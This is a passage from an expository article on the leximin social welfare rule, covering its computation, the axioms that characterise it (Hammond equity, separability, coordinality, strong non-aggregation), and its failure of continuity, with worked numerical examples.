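Under leximin, Ann's level can't have this effect. Fortemps and Pirlot use an equivalent definition that shows why, based on counting people instead of comparing places. For each welfare level, we count the people at or below it in each state. The better state is the one with the smaller count at the lowest level where the counts differ. An unaffected person adds one to both counts or to neither, so leaving that person out never changes the ranking. This property, called separability, is one of the axioms economists use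 to derive leximin.

### Raising everyone together

We can find the better of two states by sorting, but a planner may face infinitely many options and can't compare them all in pairs. There is a step-by-step method if the problem is convex, meaning that for any two options, there is another that gives everyone at least the average of their welfare in the two. Problems of allocating money and other divisible resources are often convex.

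1. Find the highest level m that everybody can have at once.
2. Fix at m everyone who can't rise above it without pushing somebody else below m.
3. Repeat both steps for the remaining people, keeping the fixed ones at their levels, until no one is left.

Suppose a computer network has two links. Link A has a capacity of 2 units and carries flows 1 and 2. Link B has a capacity of 10 units and carries flows 2 and 3. Each flow belongs to a different user, whose welfare we measure by the flow's size.

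We raise all three flows together until each reaches 1 and link A is full. Either of flows 1 and 2 could then rise only if the other fell below 1, so we fix both at 1. Link B is carrying only 2 of its 10 units of capacity, so flow 3 can keep rising until it reaches 9 and link B is full. The leximin option is (1, 1, 9).

Maximin also gives flows 1 and 2 one unit each, but it accepts any level from 1 to 9 for flow 3. The planner may therefore leave up to eight units of link B unused, even though flow 3 could use them without reducing the other flows. Utilitarianism selects (2, 0, 10), which has a total of 12 compared with leximin's 11, but gives flow 2 nothing because each unit of flow 2 takes up capacity on both links.

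Suppose link B also carries a fourth flow. After we fix flows 1 and 2, flows 3 and 4 rise together until each has 4.5, so the leximin option is (1, 1, 4.5, 4.5). If we break ties by the sum instead, any division of the nine units that gives flows 3 and 4 at least 1 each is acceptable, even (1, 1, 1, 8), because the total is always 11.

At least one person becomes fixed in every round, so the method always finishes. If nobody became fixed, then for each remaining person there would be an option that put that person above m and kept the other remaining people at m or higher. By convexity, some option would give each person at least their own average level across these options. That would put every remaining person above m, which contradicts m being the highest level they could all have.

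Convexity also guarantees that there is only one leximin-best profile. Suppose there were two, u and v. They would contain the same numbers in a different order. Among the people whose levels differ between u and v, let m be the lowest level that anyone has in either profile. Averaging u and v puts all these people above m and leaves everyone else unchanged. The average then has fewer people at m than u has, and the same number at every lower level, so leximin would rank it above u.

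For a single divisible resource, the method produces the constrained equal awards rule, a well-known way to divide an estate that is too small to meet all the claims on it. The rule gives everyone the same amount, except that anyone whose claim is smaller gets that claim in full. Bandyopadhyay, Ertemel and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Proportionality and Egalitarianism in Claims Problems*, write each award as min{c, λ}, where c is the person's claim and λ is the common ceiling at which the awards add up to the estate. With an estate of 100 and claims of 20, 50 and 100, everyone rises to 20, the first claimant stops there, and the other two continue to 40 each. The division (20, 20, 60) would also satisfy maximin applied to the awards, because its smallest award is still 20.

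### Goods that come whole

The method can fail if goods are indivisible. Suppose a single prize can go to Ann or to Bob, so the options are (3, 1) and (1, 3). The highest level both can have is 1. Either can rise above 1 without pushing the other below it, so the method fixes neither person's level and stops. The problem would disappear if an option like (2, 2) were available.

Fortemps and Pirlot describe a larger case, in which a manager assigns five tasks to five workers, one each. Every worker has rated every task from 0 to 1. Worker 1 rates no task above 0.4, so the lowest rating in any assignment is at most 0.4. Six of the 120 possible assignments reach that minimum, and Fortemps and Pirlot discuss three of them.

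| Assignment | Workers' ratings | Workers at 0.6 or below | Workers at 0.7 or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6) | 5 | 5 |
| B | (0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7) | 3 | 5 |
| C | (0.4, 0.5, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6) | 3 | 4 |

Strong Pareto excludes A but doesn't rank B against C, since worker 3 is happier in C and worker 5 is happier in B. DiscriMin ranks B and C equally, because the lower of these two workers' ratings is 0.6 in both, while leximin selects C.

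Counting people at each level, as in the table, gives a method that works for indivisible goods. We first find the assignments with the fewest people at the lowest possible level. Among those, we find the ones with the fewest people at the next level, and so on. This means solving one optimization problem for each level, which can be hard when there are many goods and people.

A lottery is another solution, because we can average probabilities even when we can't divide an apartment. Demeulemeester and Pereyra propose a leximin-style rule for such lotteries. It first minimizes the largest chance that any family gets its last choice, then the second-largest, and so on. It then does the same for each family's chance of getting one of its last two choices, and continues up the list. They prove, by averaging, that there is always exactly one best lottery under this rule, and that no other lottery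 is better for some families and at least as good for the rest. Finding it for n families requires solving at most (n³ + n²)/2 linear programs, a standard type of optimization problem, or at most 11,368 for 28 families.

They tested their rule on data from 24 cooperatives. Under the probabilistic serial rule, a standard lottery method, at least one family risked getting its last choice in 22 of the 24 cooperatives. Under their rule, this happened in only three, but fewer families could expect to get their first choice.

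### A different Rawlsian test

In *Rawlsian equity*, Ekici, Ertemel and Yenmez (2026) propose a different test for allocating goods that can't be divided, such as dormitory rooms. They accept that leximin arguably reflects Rawls's idea more directly, but point out that under leximin, people have to compare entire allocations to know whether their own room is justified. Under their test, people only have to compare themselves with one other person at a time.

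The test uses only people's rankings of the rooms. If Ann ranks a room fourth and Bob ranks it second, Ann has the stronger claim to it, because it is only her fourth choice. She has a justified complaint if Bob gets the room and she gets one she likes less. If both rank the room equally, a fixed order, such as lottery numbers, decides who has the stronger claim. An allocation is Rawlsian equitable if nobody has a justified complaint. Ekici and colleagues prove that such an allocation always exists.

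However, it may not be Pareto efficient. In one example, three people share out rooms a, b and c, and the fixed order is Ann, Bob, Carol.

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | a | b | c |
| Bob | a | b | c |
| Carol | b | a | c |

The only Rawlsian equitable allocation gives b to Ann, c to Bob and a to Carol. Ann and Carol each have the other's first choice, so swapping would make both better off and leave Bob with c. But Bob prefers b to c, and he ranks b second while Carol ranks it first. He would therefore have a justified complaint if Carol got b, so the test rules out the swap.

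Bob gains nothing from this protection. If he took b from Carol, she could claim a from Ann, because Carol ranks a second and Ann ranks it first. Ann could then claim b from Bob, since both rank it second and she comes first in the fixed order, and Bob would be back at c.

To apply maximin and leximin to the same example, we can give a first choice 3 points, a second choice 2 and a third choice 1. Everybody ranks c last and somebody has to take it, so the minimum is always 1 and maximin ranks all six allocations equally. The equitable allocation gives Ann, Bob and Carol (2, 1, 2) and the swap gives them (3, 1, 3), so leximin ranks the swap higher. Ekici and colleagues' test is stricter than maximin here, because maximin permits the swap.

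They restore efficiency by weakening the test. A person's complaint now blocks an improvement only if the improvement would also leave that person worse off. Bob gets c with or without the swap, so he can't block it. They prove that every problem has exactly one allocation that is efficient and passes the weaker test. They also prove that if this allocation isn't Rawlsian equitable, it is a Pareto improvement on every allocation that is.

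## Which axioms single out leximin?

Many rules besides leximin satisfy strong Pareto and anonymity, and economists try to separate such rules with axiomatic characterisations. A characterisation is a list of conditions, or axioms, that only one rule satisfies in full. Proving that the rule meets every axiom is usually easy. It is harder to prove that any rule meeting them all must rank every pair of profiles in the same way. Anyone who rejects the rule must then reject at least one of the axioms.

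### Hammond equity

The best-known list for leximin adds a single condition, Hammond equity, to strong Pareto and anonymity. Suppose Ann is worse off than Bob in each of two states. She does better in the first state, he does better in the second, and nobody else's welfare differs between them. Hammond equity then requires the first state to be at least as good as the second. In symbols, if

vᵢ < uᵢ < uⱼ < vⱼ

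and everyone else has the same level in u and v, then u is at least as good as v. With Ann's welfare listed first, (4, 5) must be at least as good as (1, 10). So must (2, 3), although there Ann gains only one unit and Bob loses seven.

People who measure income inequality had long used a milder condition, which goes back to Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton. Under it, a transfer from a richer to a poorer person is an improvement if the total stays the same, as in the move from (1, 10) to (3, 8). Gravel, Magdalou and Moyes (2021), in *Ranking distributions of an ordinal variable*, describe Hammond's version as the same kind of transfer without the requirement that the loss match the gain. They think it suits cases where we can rank levels but can't measure the distances between them, because "the same amount" then has no meaning.

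The condition is named after the British economist Peter Hammond, who used it in a 1976 paper on Arrow's conditions and Rawls's difference principle. He generalised the "weak equity axiom" that Sen had proposed in 1973 for dividing a fixed total income, restating it for welfare levels instead of incomes. Under Sen's axiom, if Ann would be worse off than Bob whenever they had the same income, perhaps because of a disability, the best division gives her more income than him. Utilitarianism can require the opposite. If extra income adds less welfare the more a person has, and Ann gets half as much welfare as Bob from any income, total welfare is highest when Bob gets the larger share. In *Interview of Peter J. Hammond* (Mongin 2019), Hammond said that Sen's book already contained the essentials, and that the axiom's role was to lead to an equitable rule instead of maximax. Steven Strasnick was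 working on the same problem at the time. Hammond acknowledged a debt to him, and d'Aspremont and Gevers report that Strasnick independently reached a theorem close to one of theirs.

D'Aspremont and Gevers use a strict version, which requires the state that favours the worse-off person to be better, not just at least as good. *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders* calls this version Strong Equity and the weak one Hammond equity. Maximin satisfies only the weak version, because it ranks (4, 5, 0) and (1, 10, 0) equally, where Carol is at 0 in both states.

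### A proof for two people

In 1976 Sen proved that in a society of two, leximin is the only rule that satisfies unrestricted domain, independence of irrelevant alternatives, Hammond equity and the grading principle, which is strong Pareto applied to sorted lists.

Leximin ranks x = (4, 5) strictly above y = (1, 10). Hammond equity alone implies only that x is at least as good as y, so we still have to rule out a tie. Sen does this with a third state, z, which we can set at (2, 3).

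1. By Hammond equity, z is at least as good as y. Ann rises from 1 to 2, Bob falls from 10 to 3, and she is worse off than he is in both.
2. By strong Pareto, x is better than z, because both people are better off in it.
3. By transitivity, x is better than y.

We can do the same for any two profiles x and y where x has the higher minimum. If the better-off person in y has no more than the better-off person in x, the grading principle favours x. Otherwise we choose z so that Ann's and Bob's levels lie between the two minima, and repeat the three steps. If the minima are equal, the grading principle favours the profile with the higher second level, as leximin does.

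The steps of this argument would be the same if Bob had a million in y instead of 10. A utilitarian will object to the first step, where total welfare falls from 11 to 5. Sen agreed that this objection has force if we can compare gains and losses between people. But if we can compare only levels, he thought, nobody can say that Bob loses more than Ann gains, and the equity condition becomes much more persuasive.

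The other two conditions matter because z need not be a real option. Suppose x is a tax reform, y is the present system, and the only other possible policy would give Ann 0 and Bob 20.

| State | Actual welfare | Welfare in an imagined case |
|---|---|---|
| x, the reform | (4, 5) | (4, 5) |
| y, the present system | (1, 10) | (1, 10) |
| z, the other policy | (0, 20) | (2, 3) |

Unrestricted domain requires the ranking method to work for the imagined case too, where the three steps put x above y. Independence means that people's welfare in z can't affect how x and y are ranked. The entries for x and y are the same in both columns, so x is above y in the actual case as well.

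The economist Paul Samuelson objected to such arguments because he thought welfare economics deals with one given set of preferences, so conditions that link actual cases to imagined ones have no place in it. d'Aspremont (1985), in *Axioms for Social Welfare Orderings*, explains how later writers avoided the objection. They assumed that the possible states are so varied that any three welfare profiles occur somewhere among them. Some actual state then gives Ann and Bob (2, 3), so we don't have to imagine one.

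### From two people to everyone

*Equity in Two Person Situations* (Hammond 1979) proves that if a method of social choice satisfies unrestricted domain and independence, and is equitable whenever all but two people are indifferent between the options, then it is equitable in the same sense in every choice. The result holds for three meanings of "equitable": treating states as equally good when people merely exchange levels, the grading principle, and leximin.

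For exchanges of levels, the reason is that we can produce any rearrangement by swapping two people at a time. To get from (1, 5, 9) to (9, 1, 5), we swap Ann with Bob, which gives (5, 1, 9), and then Ann with Carol. If each swap is a tie, so is the whole rearrangement.

For leximin, we also change the welfare of only two people at a time. We can compare (4, 5, 6) with (1, 10, 20), where Bob and Carol both do better.

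- (2, 5, 20) is better than (1, 10, 20), because only Ann and Bob differ and the lower of their levels rises from 1 to 2.
- (4, 5, 6) is better than (2, 5, 20), because only Ann and Carol differ and the lower of their levels rises from 2 to 4.

So (4, 5, 6) is better than (1, 10, 20), as leximin requires. If more people stood to lose, we would divide Ann's gain into more parts, one for each of them, so a rule about two people gives one person priority over any number of others.

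D'Aspremont calls this extending leximin "from inch to ell" and proves that utilitarianism extends in the same way. The two rules differ in how much of a gain is needed to offset each loss. Suppose Ann gains 3 units while Bob and Carol lose 2 each. Under utilitarianism, offsetting Bob's loss uses 2 of Ann's units, and the remaining 1 is too small to offset Carol's. Under leximin, if Ann is the worst-off throughout, any part of her gain, however small, outweighs Bob's whole loss, so there is always enough left to outweigh Carol's.

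To get from two people to many, Sen used a condition he called binary build-up, which makes this feature explicit. It applies to two states in which everybody keeps the same place in the ranking from worst-off to best-off. If one state is better for every pair in a set of pairs that together include everyone, it is better for the whole society. Utilitarianism violates this condition in the example just given, because Ann's gain outweighs Bob's loss in one pair and Carol's in another, but not both losses together. Sen considered binary build-up in some ways the least persuasive of his axioms. He added that avoiding it in the proof doesn't help, because leximin satisfies the condition whichever axioms we use to derive leximin.

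Together, these results give the standard characterisation of leximin. D'Aspremont proves that an ordering of welfare profiles is leximin if and only if it satisfies strong Pareto, anonymity and Hammond equity. Theorem 5 of d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) is about rankings of social states, so it also includes independence, and it uses the strict form of Hammond equity. Neither theorem needs an axiom about which welfare comparisons are possible.

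We need all three conditions in the list for profiles, because if we drop any one, some rule other than leximin satisfies the remaining two.

| Condition dropped | A rule that satisfies the other two | A verdict that differs from leximin's |
|---|---|---|
| Strong Pareto | Maximin | (1, 5) ties with (1, 9) |
| Anonymity | Leximin, with its remaining ties broken in Ann's favour | (5, 1) is better than (1, 5) |
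| Hammond equity | Utilitarianism | (1, 10) is better than (4, 5) |

Without strong Pareto, Hammond equity is also compatible with rules much harsher than maximin. One of them, anti-leximax, prefers the state where the best-off person has less welfare, and breaks ties by comparing the second best-off, and so on. It satisfies Hammond equity and anonymity, yet it ranks (3, 3) above (4, 9), where both people are better off. Hammond equity favours bringing two people's levels closer together, but a Pareto principle is needed to make more welfare better than less.

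The characterisation also depends on a continuous scale, since the proofs insert levels between the ones we start with. Gravel and colleagues study variables with only a few categories, such as answers to a question about life satisfaction, and find that the link between Hammond equity and leximin is much weaker there. Suppose there are three categories, 1, 2 and 3, and we give them the values 0, 3 and 5 and rank societies by the sum. This rule satisfies strong Pareto and anonymity. It also counts every Hammond transfer as an improvement, because the only possible kind moves two people from 1 and 3 to 2 and 2 (Gravel and colleagues allow the two to end up level), which raises their sum from 5 to 6. Yet the rule ranks (1, 3, 3), with a sum of 10, above (2, 2, 2), with a sum of 9, and leximin ranks them the other way.

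On a continuous scale, this couldn't happen. Hammond equity would take us from (1, 3, 3) to (1.4, 1.8, 3) and then to (1.6, 1.8, 1.9), and strong Pareto would take us from there to (2, 2, 2). Gravel and colleagues show that leximin reappears in the limit as the number of categories grows.

### Leximin or leximax

Hammond equity comes close to assuming leximin for two people. D'Aspremont and Gevers derived leximin without that axiom. They start from independence, strong Pareto and anonymity, and add separability and coordinality, the axiom that allows only comparisons of levels. Their Theorem 4 shows that a rule with these five properties must favor either the worse-off person in every two-person conflict or the better-off person in every one.

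Suppose the rule ranks (4, 5) above (1, 10). The four levels, in rising order, are 1, 4, 5 and 10. We can stretch the common scale to turn them into any other four rising numbers, such as 1, 1.01, 2 and 1,000,000. Coordinality requires the ranking to stay the same, so the rule must also rank (1.01, 2) above (1, 1,000,000). Under anonymity it doesn't matter which two people are in conflict, and under separability it doesn't matter how well off the others are. This one ranking therefore settles all conflicts of this form.

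The rule can't treat the conflicts as ties either. If (4, 5) tied with (1, 10), then (3, 5) would also tie with (1, 10), because replacing 4 with 3 doesn't change the order of the four numbers. But then (4, 5) would tie with (3, 5), which would violate strong Pareto.

Leximax, the mirror image of leximin, always favors the better-off person. It compares the best-off people first, then the second best-off, and so on. Leximax satisfies strong Pareto, since any gain raises some entry in the sorted list and lowers none. It ranks (1, 10) above (4, 5), and (0, 0, 11) above (10, 10, 10). D'Aspremont and Gevers exclude it with an axiom they call minimal equity, which is simply the condition that the rule is not leximax. They say this axiom "requires no comments". Their Theorem 7 is that leximin is the only rule left.

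In his later survey, d'Aspremont words minimal equity differently, as the extremely weak requirement that in at least one conflict between two people, the state that favours the worse-off person is at least as good. Someone might accept this only because they think raising Ann from 1 to 100 justifies lowering Bob from 102 to 101. Given the other axioms, they must also accept that raising Ann from 1 to 1.01 justifies lowering Bob from a million to 2. A utilitarian accepts the first judgment and rejects the second because of the sizes of the gains and losses, but coordinality doesn't allow a rule to depend on those sizes.

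Separability is also needed to single out leximin. D'Aspremont reports a theorem, due to Gevers and to the economist Kevin Roberts, that without it, strong Pareto, anonymity and coordinality still imply that a single rank decides every comparison in which the levels at that rank differ, but it could be any rank. With three people, a rule could compare the middle levels first, then the lowest, then the highest. Suppose Bob and Carol face a choice between (2, 8) and (4, 5). If Ann is at 1, the middle levels are 2 and 4, so the second option is better. If Ann is at 9, the middle levels are 8 and 5, so the first option is better. Separability excludes this rule because Ann is equally well off under both options and shouldn't affect the result.

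D'Aspremont and Gevers think it would be unreasonable to let indifferent people influence the choice. Sen was warier of the condition, which an earlier version of their paper had called "elimination of indifferent individuals". He found the name "spine-chilling in the choice of words" and the implications disturbing. He argued that, combined with the other axioms, a condition that seems to remove only the influence of indifferent people ends up removing that of nearly everyone whose welfare is at stake.

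### Nearly the same list for utilitarianism

In the same paper, d'Aspremont and Gevers characterise utilitarianism, their Theorem 3, and set the two lists side by side.

| Condition | Utilitarianism | Leximin |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | In the list | In the list |
| Strong Pareto | In the list | In the list |
| Anonymity | In the list | In the list |
| Separability | Satisfied, but not needed in the list | In the list |
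| Minimal equity | Satisfied, but not needed in the list | In the list |
| Only differences in welfare are comparable between people | In the list | Violated |
| Only levels of welfare are comparable between people | Violated | In the list |

The axioms for utilitarianism don't need to include separability, because every condition that forbids comparing welfare levels between people already implies it. If we add separability and minimal equity anyway, the axioms for utilitarianism and leximin differ only in the kind of comparison allowed.

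The proof for utilitarianism depends on which welfare comparisons are allowed. If only differences in welfare are comparable, we can subtract one number from Ann's levels and another from Bob's without changing the ranking. For example, (1, 9) and (4, 6) have the same total. Subtracting 1 from Ann's levels and 6 from Bob's gives (0, 3) and (3, 0). These tie by anonymity, so (1, 9) and (4, 6) tie as well. Strong Pareto then ranks any profile with a higher total above one with a lower total. If only levels are comparable, we cannot subtract different numbers from Ann's and Bob's levels, so this proof fails.

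D'Aspremont later called it a "disturbing conclusion" that this one condition could account for the whole difference between the rules. On this analysis, utilitarians and Rawlsians, whom we might expect to disagree about fairness, can agree on every ethical axiom in the table and disagree only about which information about people's welfare we can have or should use.

Even if a planner can compare both levels and differences in welfare, hardly any rules satisfy the axioms. D'Aspremont reports a 1978 theorem by Robert Deschamps and Gevers that covers societies of at least three people. If a rule satisfies strong Pareto, anonymity, separability and minimal equity, and its rankings don't change when we shift or rescale everyone's welfare together, it is either leximin or weakly utilitarian. A weakly utilitarian rule always ranks a higher total above a lower one, but may use another criterion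 to rank equal totals.

The condition on shifting the scale excludes most of the compromises. Suppose we add up the square roots of people's welfare levels. The profiles (1, 9) and (4, 4) then tie at 4. If we add 5 to every level, (6, 14) ranks above (9, 9), by about 6.19 to 6. A rule like this needs a meaningful zero point, which the theorem doesn't assume.

### Large gains and tiny losses

The most recent derivation of leximin begins with an intuition from the philosopher Thomas Scanlon. In his example, a man named Jones is in pain, trapped in equipment at a television station, and the staff can free him only by interrupting a World Cup broadcast for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thought they should do it at once, however many people were watching.

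Sakamoto (2023), in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*, turns this kind of judgment into an axiom called strong non-aggregation. It requires that for any gain, say 1 unit, there is some smaller loss, say 0.01, such that the gain to one person is worth imposing the loss on any number of others, provided that they all remain better off than that person. In the January 2025 version, he proves that leximin is the only rule that satisfies this axiom together with strong Pareto, anonymity and replication invariance. Replication invariance means that the ranking of two states doesn't change if we replace every person with k people at that person's level. For example, if a reform is an improvement for one village, it is also an improvement for a country of 700 identical villages.

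If a loss of 0.01 is small enough for a gain of 1, the proof again shows that (4, 5) ranks above (1, 10).

1. Replace Ann by 700 people at 1 and Bob by 700 people at 10.
2. Raise one of the poor from 1 to 2 and take 0.01 from each of the rich. By strong non-aggregation, the result is at least as good.
3. Do the same for each of the other poor people in turn. After 700 rounds, all the poor are at 2, and each of the rich has lost 7 units and is at 3.
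4. By strong Pareto, 700 people at 4 and 700 at 5 are better than 700 at 2 and 700 at 3.
5. By replication invariance, (4, 5) is better than (1, 10).

The third step ends in copies of (2, 3), the state z in Sen's proof. If only losses of a millionth of a unit or less were acceptable, we would need seven million copies instead of 700, but the conclusion would be the same.

Sakamoto sorts earlier characterisations into three groups, according to whether they rely on comparisons of levels alone, on equity axioms like Hammond's, or on conditions that leave both leximin and utilitarianism as possibilities. He counts his own as a fourth kind. One technical advantage is that he doesn't have to assume that the rule can rank every pair of states, since this follows from the other axioms. Another is that he assumes we can measure gains and losses and compare them between people, so leximin's indifference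 to their size can't be due to a lack of information.

He describes the result as an extreme form of fairness that the axioms produce unintentionally. He doesn't recommend leximin on this basis, and goes on to look for less extreme rules. The trouble comes from the words "any number". A loss of 0.01 is trivial for one person, but with a million losers, strong non-aggregation makes it acceptable to give up 10,000 units of welfare to gain 1. Replication invariance then makes it possible to impose the trivial loss on the same people repeatedly.

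### Do the theorems justify leximin?

Sen chose his axioms to separate the different parts of the Rawlsian view so that we can judge each on its merits. He wrote that he had not meant them to provide a "justification" of leximin, and that Rawls hadn't looked for one of that kind either. He put transparency above immediate appeal, which is why he used binary build-up instead of conditions that look more attractive. Attractive axioms can together have an unattractive consequence that nobody notices until someone proves it.

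Sen also criticised Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism for defining welfare so that one could only add it up. He wanted a justification to begin "somewhat more distant from the ultimate destination". Hammond equity is open to a similar complaint. Anyone who doubts that Ann's small gain should outweigh Bob's large loss will doubt the axiom for the same reason, so the two-person proof gives them no new reason to accept leximin. The proof is more useful to someone who accepts Hammond equity and strong Pareto but hopes to avoid leximin, because it shows that they cannot.

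The theorem based on coordinality starts from axioms less close to leximin, but how much support it gives depends on why we accept coordinality. If we can't compare gains and losses between people, leximin follows from the remaining axioms partly because we lack the information that other rules need. If we can, accepting coordinality means ignoring what we know, and that needs a moral defence. In an example he gave Mongin, Hammond judged that a few extra euros are worth less to a rich person who might spend them on a better bottle of wine than to a poor mother whose child will die without medicine. He admitted that this judgment is partly ethical. Most people would make the same judgment, which compares the sizes of two people's gains.

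All the lists also depend on welfarism, the position that only welfare counts. D'Aspremont repeats an example from Sen that tests it. Suppose the welfare levels of a rich person and a poor person change from (10, 4) to (8, 7). In the first version, a redistributive tax causes the change. In the second, the rich person is a cheerful motorcyclist who falls into a ditch, and the poor person is a morose pedestrian who greatly enjoys the sight. The numbers are the same, so a welfarist rule that favours the tax must also favour the accident. Leximin favours both, and so does utilitarianism, since total welfare rises from 14 to 15. The example therefore gives no reason to prefer one rule to the other, but it does give a reason to doubt welfarism, which both characterisations need.

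Hammond moved away from leximin. He told Mongin that it was nice to have appealing axioms that narrow the choice to leximin and utilitarianism, but that the final choice seemed to require "deeper principles". In his later work on rational choice, he came to agree with Harsanyi that people in the original position should maximise expected utility, though he wanted to define utility differently.

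## Why can no continuous rule replace leximin?

An arbitrarily small change in one person's welfare can reverse leximin's ranking of two states. Leximin ranks (1, 9) above (1, 2), but if Ann, whose welfare is listed first, has even slightly more than 1 in the second state, it ranks that state higher. Maximin and utilitarianism are continuous, so their rankings never reverse in this way. No continuous rule can both count every gain and give the worse-off Hammond's priority.

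Leximin lacks the property economists call continuity. Suppose a sequence of profiles converges to a profile v. If every profile in the sequence is at least as good as some fixed profile u, continuity requires v to be at least as good as u. Likewise, if u is at least as good as every profile in the sequence, it must be at least as good as v.

### Three conditions that clash

Strong Pareto, Hammond equity and continuity contradict each other, and two people are enough to prove it.

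1. By Hammond equity, (1 + 1/k, 2) is at least as good as (1, 9) for every whole number k from 2 upwards. Ann rises from 1 to 1 + 1/k, Bob falls from 9 to 2, and she is worse off than he is in both states.
2. As k grows, (1 + 1/k, 2) approaches (1, 2). By continuity, (1, 2) is at least as good as (1, 9).
3. By strong Pareto, (1, 9) is strictly better than (1, 2), which is a contradiction.

Sakamoto gives a similar proof with (1, 2) and (1, 3). The argument uses neither anonymity nor transitivity, and it works for rankings that leave some pairs of states uncompared. It extends to larger societies if we add people whose welfare is the same in every profile.

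In the first step, Bob loses seven units so that Ann can gain 1/k. Under Hammond equity, his loss never outweighs her gain, however small the gain is. By continuity, the same holds when she gains nothing, so Bob's seven units have no value even when nobody benefits from taking them away.

Any two of the conditions are compatible.

| Rule | Strong Pareto | Hammond equity | Continuity | (1.01, 2) against (1, 9) | (1, 2) against (1, 9) |
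|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leximin | Yes | Yes | No | First is better | Second is better |
| Maximin | No | Yes | Yes | First is better | Tie |
| Sum of welfare | Yes | No | Yes | Second is better | Second is better |

Maximin is continuous because the minimum can't change by more than the largest change in any one person's welfare. Someone who accepts Hammond equity therefore has a reason to keep maximin despite its ties, because they can't count Bob's gain in the last column as an improvement without accepting a jump somewhere in the social ranking.

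Strong Pareto and continuity together conflict with Hammond equity, but they are compatible with the Pigou-Dalton condition, which approves only transfers in which nothing is lost. For two people, ranking distributions by twice the lower level plus the higher level satisfies strong Pareto, continuity and Pigou-Dalton.

The strict version of Hammond equity requires that the transfer make society strictly better. Sakamoto proves that, for societies of at least four people, this requirement conflicts with continuity even if we give up every Pareto principle.

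- Raising the second person to 4.5 can't make things worse. By strict equity, (0, 4.5, 6 − 1/k, 10) is better than (0, 4, 6, 10) for every k from 2 upwards, and continuity removes the 1/k.
- Lowering that person back to 4 can't make things worse either, because (1/k, 4, 6, 10) is better than (0, 4.5, 6, 10) for every k. So (0, 4, 6, 10) ties with (0, 4.5, 6, 10).
- By the same reasoning, (0, 4.5, 6, 10) ties with (0, 4.5, 5.5, 10).

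By transitivity, (0, 4, 6, 10) ties with (0, 4.5, 5.5, 10), but strict equity requires the second to be better. In this argument, a person's gain matters only through equity, so strong Pareto is not the cause of the original clash.

### The axioms that single out maximin

*A characterization of maximin* (Bosmans and Ooghe, 2013) proves that maximin is the only rule that satisfies anonymity, weak Pareto, continuity and Hammond equity. The standard list of axioms for leximin has strong Pareto instead of weak Pareto and does not include continuity.

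The proof has two parts. The first shows that the state with the higher minimum must be better. We use two more profiles to rank (5, 4, 6) above (1, 10, 20).

1. (5, 4, 6) is better than (2.5, 3, 3) by weak Pareto.
2. (2.5, 3, 3) is at least as good as (2, 30, 30) by Hammond equity, applied first to Ann and Bob and then to Ann and Carol.
3. (2, 30, 30) is better than (1, 10, 20) by weak Pareto.

The second part shows that states with equal minima must tie. If we add 1/k to both levels in (1, 5), the minimum rises above 1, so the result is better than (1, 9). If we subtract 1/k from both, the result is worse than (1, 9). Both results approach (1, 5) as k grows, so by continuity (1, 5) is at least as good and at least as bad as (1, 9). Maximin's indifference to Bob's gain therefore follows from continuity if the minimum decides whenever two states have different minima.

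Bosmans and Ooghe's main theorem uses a weaker equity condition because they doubt that Hammond equity always reduces inequality. Hammond equity ranks (11, 11, 1000, 1000) at least as high as (10, 100, 1000, 1000), since the first person gains one unit and the second loses 89. But the second person falls further behind the two richest, and the sum of the gaps between all pairs rises from 3,870 to 3,956. Inequality also rises by common measures such as the Gini index. The weaker condition applies only if one person is worst off and everyone else is equally well off, as in the step from (2, 30, 30) to (2.5, 3, 3). In such cases inequality falls by any reasonable measure, so an egalitarian who rejects Hammond equity for this reason can still arrive at maximin.

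*A characterization of the maximin social ordering* (Miyagishima 2010) omits anonymity from its axioms. Bosmans and Ooghe accept this for complete orderings but object that an incomplete ranking could satisfy the other axioms without being maximin. Their example compares two states only if the same person is worst off in both. It therefore fails to rank (2, 5) above (1, 0), where both people gain, which violates weak Pareto. Neither the three steps above nor the second part uses anonymity, so Miyagishima's axioms seem to be enough for both complete and incomplete rankings.

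The choice between maximin and leximin can also be seen as a choice between continuity and separability, the condition that people unaffected by a choice have no influence on it. Bosmans (2005), in *Comparing Degrees of Inequality Aversion*, considers all anonymous orderings that favour the state with the higher minimum whenever the minima differ. Among these, maximin is the only continuous one and leximin the only separable one. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) illustrates maximin's failure of separability with (1, 7, 8) and (1, 3, 5). Maximin ranks these states equally, but if the first person has 11 in both instead of 1, it ranks the first state higher. The first person's position therefore determines whether the other two people's gains count, even though that position is the same in both states.

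### When the measurements contain errors

Suppose a planner must choose between X, where Ann and Bob truly have (10, 20), and Y, where they truly have (10, 90). Leximin ranks Y above X. But if a survey puts Ann at 10.01 in X and 10 in Y, leximin applied to the survey selects X, and Bob gets 70 units less. The choice is the same even if a better survey puts Ann at 10.0001 in X. Leximin selects Y only when the error is exactly zero or favours Y.

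Gonzalez and Pnevmatikos (2023), in *A Story of Consistency*, describe continuity as stability under small changes in people's welfare. They require that if a rule selects an option at every profile in a converging sequence, that option is also among its choices at the limit. Utilitarianism and maximin meet this requirement. Leximin fails it here, because it selects X however small the error is, but not when the error is zero.

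Maximin would also select X based on the survey, but by its own standard this is no mistake, since X and Y have the same true minimum. More generally, if no figure is wrong by more than e, choosing the highest measured minimum gives a true minimum at most 2e below the highest available. But Bob still gets 20 instead of 90 under either rule, so anyone who thinks his gain matters has no reason to switch from leximin to maximin because of measurement errors.

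Measurement errors limit how much leximin improves on maximin in practice. If the planner measures Ann separately in each option on a fine scale, the two figures will almost never be equal. Leximin's choice will then almost always depend on the noise in Ann's figures rather than on Bob's position. If that noise is as likely to favour X as Y, leximin selects X about half the time.

One remedy, treating minima that differ by less than, say, 0.5 as equal, leads to cycles. Among (10, 50), (10.4, 40) and (10.8, 30), the first beats the second and the second beats the third, because in each pair the minima count as equal and the higher levels decide. But the third beats the first, because their minima differ by more than 0.5. Rounding every figure to a whole number before applying leximin avoids cycles, but the ranking can then jump when a figure moves from 10.49 to 10.51.

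If the planner knows that the choice doesn't affect Ann, a better remedy is to enter the same figure for her in both options. Because leximin is separable, an error in that figure doesn't change the ranking. The option that gives Bob 90 rather than 20 ranks higher whether Ann is at 10 or 12. So the jumps are most troublesome when the choice has a large effect on others and has, or might have, a slight effect on the worst-off person.

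### Why leximin has no formula

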